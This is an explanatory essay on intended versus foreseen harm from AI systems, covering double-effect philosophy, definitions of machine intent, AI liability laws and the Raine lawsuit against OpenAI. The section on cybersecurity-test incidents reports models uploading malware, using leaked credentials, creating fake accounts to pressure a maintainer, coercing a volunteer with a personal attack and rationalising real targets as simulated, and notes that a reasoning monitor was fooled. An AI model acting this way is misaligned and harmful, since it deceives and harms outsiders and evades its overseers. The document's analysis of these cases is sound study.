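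Most cases will depend on proportionality, the requirement that the good be serious enough to justify the harm. Suppose the crisis chatbot's good replies save about 20 lives a year and its bad ones cause two deaths, and the company could save $3 million a year by switching to a cheaper model that gives twice as many bad replies. The company would intend no more harm than before, and the chatbot would still prevent far more deaths than it caused. But the switch would add two expected deaths a year, and the company would get all the benefit. Proportionality has to apply to each such decision, because if it applied only to the product as a whole, a company could justify almost any cost cut to a very useful product.

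### Anthropic's constitution and the people behind a message

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the character and behaviour it wants them to have. In it, Anthropic is unusually open about reasoning in terms of policies. Because Claude usually cannot check who is writing to it, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that context and ask which way of responding would be best overall.

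The constitution says that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It allows other tasks even if most people asking have bad motives, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

The document gives no formula, but a simple one shows how both results can follow. Let p be the share of harmful users, B the average benefit of helping a harmless one, and H the average harm that results from helping a harmful one. Helping does more good than refusing when

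(1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently p < B / (B + H)

If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, helping is better as long as fewer than 80% of users would cause harm. One harmful user in a million is enough to justify refusal only if the harm is about a million times the benefit, as it might be with instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. A weakness of the formula is that it lets a great many trivial benefits outweigh one person's death, as Scanlon's example of Jones and the World Cup helps to show.

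Other considerations in the constitution include how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether the only people at risk have consented. Context can also change who is likely to be asking. For instance, Claude may say more about maximum doses of a medicine when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes lie about this.

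The intention that matters in this reasoning is mainly the user's. Clear signs of malice can be a reason for Claude to refuse a request it would otherwise help with. Choosing an overall policy depends on foresight, because it requires estimating what will happen if everyone who sends the same message gets the same kind of reply. Anthropic does not intend the harm that some of these users will do, but it accepts that harm in advance by allowing Claude to help the whole group.

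So far this fits Enoch's view of institutions quite well. But the constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for harm it causes directly than for harm other people freely choose to do with its help, so it does not simply tell Claude to produce the best total outcome. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Both may have done wrong, but the first is more culpable. Enoch, by contrast, is inclined to think that even a question about other people's wrongdoing is out of place.

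It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. These apply when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing, even if it does not want anyone to die. They restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent such attacks by any available means.

Aims matter more directly in the constitution's guidance on dependence. Anthropic does not want Claude to try to foster excessive reliance on itself when that isn't in a person's real interest, but it accepts reliance the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The companion company's app would go against this guidance because the company trained it to keep people talking whether or not they would be glad of it afterwards.

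## What if the trained system itself aims at the harm?

A political leader deciding whether to go to war may foresee that some of her soldiers will murder civilians. In *Foreseeing Intended Harm*, Enoch asks how this should affect her decision. Enoch argues that at her level the deaths are foreseen rather than intended harm, because the soldiers will intend them and she will not. The deaths do not necessarily make the war unjustified, but she must take them into account.

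Enoch also argues that the murders matter to her decision only because of the harm they do. On this view, she has equally strong reasons to avoid a plan that will lead to ten murders by her troops and a plan that will lead to ten deaths from stray shells. He also discusses a slightly different view, on which the murders count somewhat more because they are wrongs as well as deaths.

A developer can foresee a harm without intending it, even when theTRAINED system aims at that harm. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to negotiate with a shop's suppliers and rewards it for low prices. Tests show that in about one negotiation in a thousand, the agent threatens to post false reviews unless the supplier gives in. The supplier's fear is a means to the agent's goal. But the company never asked for threats and would pay a little more to be rid of them, so it only foresees them. If it kept the threats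 because they saved money, it would intend them too.

Comparing the company to the leader understates the company's responsibility in one way. A leader does little to shape her soldiers' characters, and each soldier is responsible for what he chooses to do. Many people think a foreseen harm counts less against someone if another person freely chooses to inflict it. The company can hardly use this defence, because it chose the data and rewards that made its agent willing to threaten people, and no other responsible person made the threat.

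A closer comparison is an officer who promotes soldiers for the number of enemy bodies they report, knowing that some will kill civilians to raise the count. She still doesn't intend those deaths, since she would be glad if all the dead were enemy fighters. But she has given her soldiers a motive to kill civilians, and she could remove it by changing the promotion rule.

The extra weight Enoch gives to wrongs may not apply to an AI agent, because it depends on the soldiers doing wrong, and an AI agent may not be capable of wrongdoing. The company would still have a practical reason to worry more about an agent that uses harm as a means than about one that makes mistakes. If a filter stops the negotiating agent from threatening false reviews, the agent may start threatening to report suppliers to the tax office, whereas a chatbot that sometimes gives bad replies at random does not look for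 a way around a filter.

### Defining intention for a machine

Several researchers have tried to define intention for machines without settling whether machines are conscious. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. On his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who hits his target with an improbable long-range shot still intended to hit it. The agent also intends whatever it must bring about to achieve the result.

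Ashton's definition of oblique intent covers side effects that are almost certain if the agent's plan succeeds, even if the plan is likely to fail. In his version of the airliner case, the bomb is unreliable. If it has a 10% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But they will almost certainly die if the bomber's plan works, so he obliquely intends their deaths, even if the bomb turns out to be a dud.

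One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad. It lets a court infer that an agent aimed at a result if the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this as what courts do when, for example, someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But a person driving to the shops could have made a crash less likely by staying at home, and hardly anyone would say the driver intends to crash. The clause would also classify the bomber's oblique intent as direct intent, which removes the distinction Ashton wanted to draw.

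Ashton also suggests that a system with a fixed policy is arguably committed, from the day of its release, to acting in certain ways if particular situations arise. The negotiating agent would then already have a conditional intention, in Ferrero's sense, to threaten certain suppliers. He notes the awkward implication that, under the English law on attempts, such a system might count as committing a crime as soon as someone switched it on.

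Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that separates means from side effects more cleanly. They represent a decision as a diagram of causes and effects, with a number for how much the agent values the outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

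In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, the trouble and risk of starting the fire take away 1, and he doesn't care about the garage or the car. Burning the garage is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. The test is whether doing nothing would be worth at least 9 if a given outcome were guaranteed anyway.

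| Outcome guaranteed if Bob does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob gets the insurance money | 10 | Intended, as his end |
| The garage burns down and the insurer pays | 10 | Intended, as his means |
| Alice loses her car | 0 | Side effect |

Kamm's counterfactual test depends on what Bob would do if the fire did not have a certain effect, whereas this one depends on what he would do if the effect came about without the fire. Both tests give the same result for Bob. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns that narrow definitions can allow unacceptable outcomes to be passed off as unintended side effects, and it adds oblique intent to two earlier counterfactual definitions.

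An observer who doesn't know what a system values can still apply a version of Ward and colleagues' test by guaranteeing an outcome in advance and watching whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. The researchers wanted the program to collect the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was put directly in front of the program, it still carried on to the end, so it had learned to run to the right and was not aiming at the coin.

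The test is less reliable for language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make explosives. But it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the prompt named C-4, or the name may have made it more cautious. Telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed can accidentally change what it notices or how it weighs its goals.

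An earlier paper, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), tried to build the whole doctrine into machines. It expressed the conditions in formal logic so that a program could check whether an action was forbidden, whether its benefits exceeded its harms by a set amount, and whether the agent intended any harm or used it as a means. To decide whether a harm was a means, the program deleted every statement about the people and objects involved in it and checked whether the good effect still followed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admitted that this definition was "far from perfect". Their method could in principle check any kind of AI system, but only if the system exposed the information the checks needed, and a language model has no list of its intentions for a program to read.

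### Whether the law should say that AI systems intend things

Ashton points out that someone who deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. An owner whose system learned to do something criminal by itself is a harder case. The owner may have been negligent, but serious crimes often require more than negligence. The owner is not an accomplice either, because an accomplice must help someone else commit a crime, and software cannot legally commit one. Ashton hopes that a clear definition of intention for machines would at least make it harder for owners to say they didn't know what their systems were trying to do.

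Ayres and Balkin (2024) take the opposite approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They hold that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, and worry that companies will escape liability wherever the law requires intention. They propose using objective standards instead, judging whether the people who designed, trained or used a system took reasonable care.

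Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a politician. Under US law, a politician who sues a newspaper for libel must show that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot knew or was reckless. They would treat it like a product with a possible design defect, and ask whether its designers had tested it and filtered its output properly. Politicians must meet this standard partly because journalists who feared being sued over honest mistakes might stay silent, and a chatbot has no freedom of speech to protect.

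Where a legal rule can't do without intention, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption is convenient, but it ignores the difference between means and side effects. If the negotiating agent's threats frightened a supplier into a deal that later bankrupted him, the agent would count as intending both the fear and the bankruptcy if both were foreseeable.

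Gervais and Nay reply in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that people who deny that machines have intentions underestimate how far the law has already moved away from inner mental states. In Lucy v Zehmer (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said afterwards that he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he was serious. Courts also attribute intentions to companies. Gervais and Nay therefore ask when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as deciding whether a contract is binding. The person or company behind the system would bear the responsibility. Gervais and Nay support their argument with experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures and devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed.

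Both proposals would hold people and companies responsible, and neither would make AI systems legal persons. They differ mainly in how closely a court would look at what the system was trying to do. Suppose the agent threatened only suppliers who refused its price, and stopped as soon as they gave in. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, this pattern would be good evidence that the agent was using fear as a means. Under Ayres and Balkin's, the court would mostly ask whether the company had tested for threats and tried to prevent them.

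Their approach is simpler and probably good enough for most compensation claims. Gervais and Nay's is more useful where a rule depends on purpose. But a court that decided the agent had frightened suppliers on purpose would still need separate evidence that the company intended this. Inferring the company's purpose from the agent's would be like treating the leader in Enoch's example as if she had ordered the murders.

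*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes another way to trace responsibility back to people. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as one for foresight, and its safeguards as one for care. It would then map how the developer, the user and anyone who had modified the system contributed to the harm. In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the agents.

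A system's safeguards are good evidence of how careful people were, because people chose them, but its goals are weaker evidence of what anyone intended. The CoinRun program ran to the end of the level very consistently, and a court that inferred its developers' intentions from this would have got them wrong.

### Models that attacked real targets during tests

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reviewed cases in which AI models had attacked real outsiders during security tests. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In Anthropic's tests, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose.

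The most serious cases in both reviews involved Claude Mythos 5. In Anthropic's test, the model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In AISI's test, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

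Anthropic found no evidence in its own four incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise. But a system can use harm as a means even if its final goal is innocent. Mythos 5 needed someone's login details, and it would have had no reason to upload the software if it had already had a way in. It therefore intended the break-in by Ward and colleagues' test. The time the victims spent cleaning up would be a side effect.

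A separate incident is closer to the terror bomber. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer refused to add an autonomous agent's code to a software library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. The attack could pressure him only if it damaged his reputation or made him fear that it would.

Whether Mythos 5 intended to attack real people depends partly on what it believed. In Ward and colleagues' version of the case of the man who plans to kill his uncle, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian without realising it is his uncle. He doesn't intend that death, although he wanted his uncle dead. If Mythos 5 really thought it was in a simulation, it similarly didn't intend to attack anyone real.

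In its written reasoning during Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this when it first disclosed the incident in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By September, Anthropic had decided it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the test with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. During the test, the model had also noted several times that its next step would work whether or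 not its surroundings were real.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise covered the company because it shared the fictional target's name. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model stopped when it discovered its mistake, but usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the test.

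Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Ashton borrows an example from another legal scholar, in which two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If he kills a person without being sure what he is shooting at, he is reckless, but if they had agreed that he should shoot even if he recognised a person, he would be a murderer. Mythos 5 seems closer to the reckless hunter because it stopped when the evidence left no doubt, though it had ignored a great deal of evidence before that.

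AISI researchers quoted by Axios were at first unsure when Mythos 5 had understood, during its test, that its actions were real (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies.

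These findings make it hard to explain the attack as an honest mistake. They do not show exactly what the model believed at the time, since a direct question may make it consider something it had ignored.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic judged this incident more harshly than its own. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. The charge of dishonesty is easier to support than a claim that the model meant to harm a real person, because fake accounts are useful only if somebody believes they are real. The model's plan therefore required deception whether or not it thought the maintainer was real.

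### What the developers could foresee

Neither Anthropic nor AISI intended these attacks on outsiders, because their tests would have worked at least as well if the models had stayed inside the exercise. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched a computer's running processes for users' login details. Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of anything this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. From the milder cases, Anthropic could have foreseen that a model might behave recklessly, but perhaps not how far it would go.

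AISI had more reason to expect trouble, because it had chosen to connect the models to the internet with some of their safeguards switched off. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI admitted these choices had partly enabled the behaviour, although it had not anticipated the extent or severity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

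The strongest criticism of the testers concerns monitoring, and it holds whether or not they could have predicted these particular attacks. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn defended AISI's experiment as reasonable practice, but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Someone who lets a powerful system act on the internet needs to watch it because they can't predict everything it will do. In legal terms, this criticism is closer to an accusation of negligence than of knowingly causing harm.

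Anthropic now knows much more. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time, always after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke this behaviour and thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, so the 30% does not predict how often customers' agents will attack strangers. But if Anthropic ran a similar test with open internet access and no monitoring, it could no longer call an attack on outsiders a surprise.

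Anthropic has less control over its models' motives than the officer has over her promotion rule. It searched its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. More training on good behaviour reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Anthropic has also introduced monitors that can block an attack in progress, and found that they reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

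## Do today's AI laws ask about intention or about effects?

The AI laws of Texas, California, Colorado and the European Union apply to the people and companies behind an AI system, and do not depend on whether the system itself can intend anything. The laws differ on whether those people and companies must have intended a harm, or whether it is enough that the harm happened or that they should have foreseen it.

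### Aims in Texas, aims or effects in Europe

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. It also bans systems meant to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Feeney*, a case about hiring preferences for veterans.

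Another section covers systems that someone develops or deploys with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights. This is much narrower than intention in the double effect debate. Suppose a mayor deploys a chatbot that gives his opponents' supporters the wrong polling date. He intends to stop them voting as a means of keeping his job, but his lawyer could argue that this is not his sole intent.

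In its analysis of the bill, the Texas Legislature noted witnesses' concerns that AI systems might "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes. The Act's bans on encouraging harm and on discrimination do not cover inadvertent harm, but some of its other parts would better suit a law about carelessness. It presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, and it protects a defendant who discovers a violation through testing, though someone who intended a violation would rarely need testing to discover it. These parts may be left over from Capriglione's earlier draft of the bill, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, which used the broader concept of "algorithmic discrimination".

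Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act's bans in court. He must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. If the company cannot correct it, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000. After a complaint, he can demand a system's performance measurements, its known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected these powers to expose many businesses to review. The records he obtains could show what harm a developer foresaw, but a developer would not break the law just by foreseeing harm.

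The EU's AI Act has a broader test. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that manipulate people "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" their behaviour. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text. The ban applies only to systems using subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

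AI Law Decoded's *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act* traces the phrase about effects to an EU directive on unfair commercial practices. It also quotes the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which apply the ban even if the distortion happens "without the intent of the provider or deployer". But a harmful effect alone does not violate the ban. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that all the conditions must be met, so a developer whose system makes a genuine mistake has not broken this rule, however serious the result.

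Article 5 doesn't specify whether "purposefully" covers a purpose that a system acquired in training, or only one that a person had. The German regulator says the ban is meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This is close to Quinn's objection to the terror bomber, but the EU does not require the developer to have intended the distortion.

### An excuse that California removed and a duty that Colorado abandoned

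Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law does not create a new offence, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, said that AI had coaxed children into self-harm and that her law would ensure accountability, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

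It is narrow because defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Suppose a chat app learns to plead with its users, to its developer's surprise. The developer cannot defend itself by saying that the app did this on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the pleading. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, but the second will fail if the developer's tests had shown the pleading before release.

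Colorado came closest to a general AI law based on foreseeable risk. Its 2024 Act would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". "High-risk" systems were those that help make important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Technology companies warned that the law would drive businesses out of the state, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

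The following month, Colorado repealed the Act before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Neither version is therefore in force in December 2026. The new law focuses on notices, documentation and consumers' rights. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that it drops the duty of care. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that it limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

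That limit would matter a great deal if legislators applied it to chatbots. A company that markets its chatbot for homework can easily foresee that some pupils will tell it about their despair, even though the company didn't intend that use.

Foreseeability still matters in ordinary product liability law. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

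### The chatbot and the companion app under each test

The crisis chatbot company foresees two deaths a year but intends none. The companion company seems to intend to make its users unable to stop using its app, and it foresees that some will lose their friends.

| Test | Crisis chatbot | Companion app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas: intentionally aiming to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Not covered, because the company wants people to get help | Not covered, because dependence is not on the list |
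| EU: manipulation with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Probably not covered, unless the bad replies manipulate or deceive people | Probably covered, if the pleas of loneliness are purposefully manipulative and cause significant harm |
| California AB 316: no defence that the AI acted autonomously | The company loses one excuse, but families must still prove their case | The same |
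| California design defect: consumers' expectations, or risks against benefits | Depends largely on whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost | Users have a stronger case, because the dangerous feature does them little good |
| Colorado's 2024 Act: reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | Not covered, because the chatbot does not decide about jobs, housing or similar matters | Not covered, for the same reason |

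The Texas ban doesn't cover the companion company, even though the company intends a harm, because the legislature listed other harms. The EU rule covers it even if the company says dependence was only a side effect. So the outcome depends as much on which harms and methods legislators included as on the state of mind they required.

The competitor that withholds a helpline number as an experiment would probably escape the Texas ban too, because it isn't aiming to encourage self-harm.

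### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They amended their claim in October, and a *News Alert* (2025) for the press announced that new evidence changed their theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

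The evidence consists mainly of OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, which the Raines quote in their *First Amended Complaint*. In July 2022 OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec. It now instructed ChatGPT to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources, and added that ChatGPT "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations".

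The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. They interpret the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the words they quote are narrower, since someone who says he feels suicidal is not obviously asking for content that promotes suicide. The press sheet also says the February change downgraded the ban on encouraging self-harm, but the complaint acknowledges that the new text still said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". There could be a good reason to stop a chatbot from ending such conversations, because a flat refusal may leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to.

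The Raines allege that OpenAI's change to its guidelines "was intentional", but intentionally changing a rule is different from intending the harm that follows. By their account, OpenAI wanted engagement, and it did not need anyone to die to get it. Their side expects to prove that OpenAI acted "with full knowledge" that deaths would follow, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, which is an allegation that OpenAI foresaw the deaths, not that it intended them.

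Their allegation about dependence comes closer to intended harm. They say OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and flattery to make users psychologically dependent. If a jury accepted this, OpenAI would have intended the dependence and might have foreseen the deaths, which would put it in a similar position to the companion company.

The legal claims changed less than the press sheet suggests. The Raines are still suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. TIME reported that their lawyers must prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. This is roughly what they need to prove for punitive damages, which California allows for a "conscious disregard" of people's safety as well as for an intention to injure. The defective design claim requires neither disregard nor intention, only that a defective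 product helped to cause the death.

Two other allegations tell us more about what OpenAI knew. The Raines say that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended the conversations or notified his parents. The flags would be a warning about one identifiable person, but the Raines would still have to show that an employee saw them, or that OpenAI should have arranged for someone to. They also point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single messages, but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, so it doesn't show what the company knew while Adam was alive.

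### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also argued that he had suicidal thoughts before using ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use, which forbid using it for self-harm. OpenAI included "unforeseeable use" among its defences, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

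OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The claim about causation could be a serious defence, since a person who was already suicidal might have died without ChatGPT. The claim about unforeseeable use seems weaker. OpenAI evidently expected conversations about suicide, because the Model Spec contained instructions for them. AB 316 would not exclude either argument, because neither relies on the chatbot having acted autonomously.

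No court appears to have decided whether the Raines' allegations are true. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve California lawsuits against OpenAI, including theirs, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which accuse OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

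### Florida's civil suit and two verdicts against Meta

Florida is suing OpenAI and Altman, separately from its criminal investigation, according to coverage linked in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The state alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. This allegation concerns what the company knew, and even if true, it would not show that OpenAI wanted anyone to come to harm.

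A state can also accuse a company of misleading the public, often without having to prove intent, because many state consumer protection laws require only that a statement was likely to mislead. The crisis chatbot company would be safer from such a claim if it published its 1% failure rate, but its users would be in just as much danger.

Florida's suit contains allegations, but juries have already found against Meta over its social media products. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, and a jury later found it liable. The repeated warnings that Ramsden and Loring describe are evidence of what Meta knew, but not that it wanted children to come to harm. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that, in a separate case in Los Angeles, a judge has refused to overturn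 a $6 million verdict holding Meta and Google responsible for damage to a young woman's mental health. She says their platforms got her hooked in childhood.

The Los Angeles case is the closer precedent for the companion app because it concerned how a product keeps people using it. Neither verdict settles how juries will treat a chatbot, whose replies come from the company's own system rather than from other users.

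### Why legislators might require intent

Baker Botts' *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act* describes the Texas approach as an attempt to balance innovation with consumer protection. An intent test gives companies fair warning. A developer knows what it intends and can avoid intending its chatbot to encourage suicide, but it can't know in advance every way a chatbot with millions of users will fail.

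A developer has fair warning of the failures it has measured, even if it can't predict every other one. Drivers and doctors also have to use reasonable care without a complete list of forbidden mistakes. Lack of fair warning is therefore a good argument against punishing a company for an unexpected failure, but a much weaker one against holding it responsible for a known fault that it could have fixed cheaply.

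Intent tests also protect useful products. On the figures used earlier, the crisis chatbot's good replies save about 20 lives a year and its bad ones cause two deaths. Suppose the company had to pay $5 million for every death the chatbot caused, with no credit for those it prevented. The company would owe $10 million a year, which it could avoid by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide. About 18 more people would then die each year, and their families probably could not sue successfully, because they could not show that a good reply would have saved their relative.

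This is a serious objection to the Raines' request that ChatGPT automatically end conversations involving self-harm if real chatbots do nearly as much good as the invented one, which is unknown. But it applies only to laws that count harms and ignore benefits. A court that weighs a design's risks against its benefits can consider all 20 lives, and can still find against a company that ignored a safer design. Juries may do this badly, though, since Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for doing the same kind of weighing.

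### Why they might look at effects

Intention is hard to prove, especially when a company can train a system on a reward without writing down what it hopes the system will learn. If the system learned a behaviour in training, perhaps nobody intended it. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards are meant to deal with this problem. Effects tests also give developers a reason to reduce harm they foresee but don't intend. A developer in Texas can leave such harm in place without breaking that state's ban.

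But effects can be as hard to prove as intent, because a court could seldom tell which deaths the crisis chatbot had caused. An intent test has the advantage that Texas can act before anyone has died if a deployed system was built to encourage suicide. The EU gets some of the same benefit by covering manipulation that is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm.

The case for effects tests is simpler from the victims' point of view. Someone who dies after an AI system's bad reply loses as much as someone whose death a developer wanted, and her family needs the money just as badly. Defenders of intent tests can accept this and still distinguish compensation from condemnation. A company can owe a family money for a careless design, but it has not done the same thing as a company that intends its system to encourage suicide, and the state would mislead people by treating the two alike.

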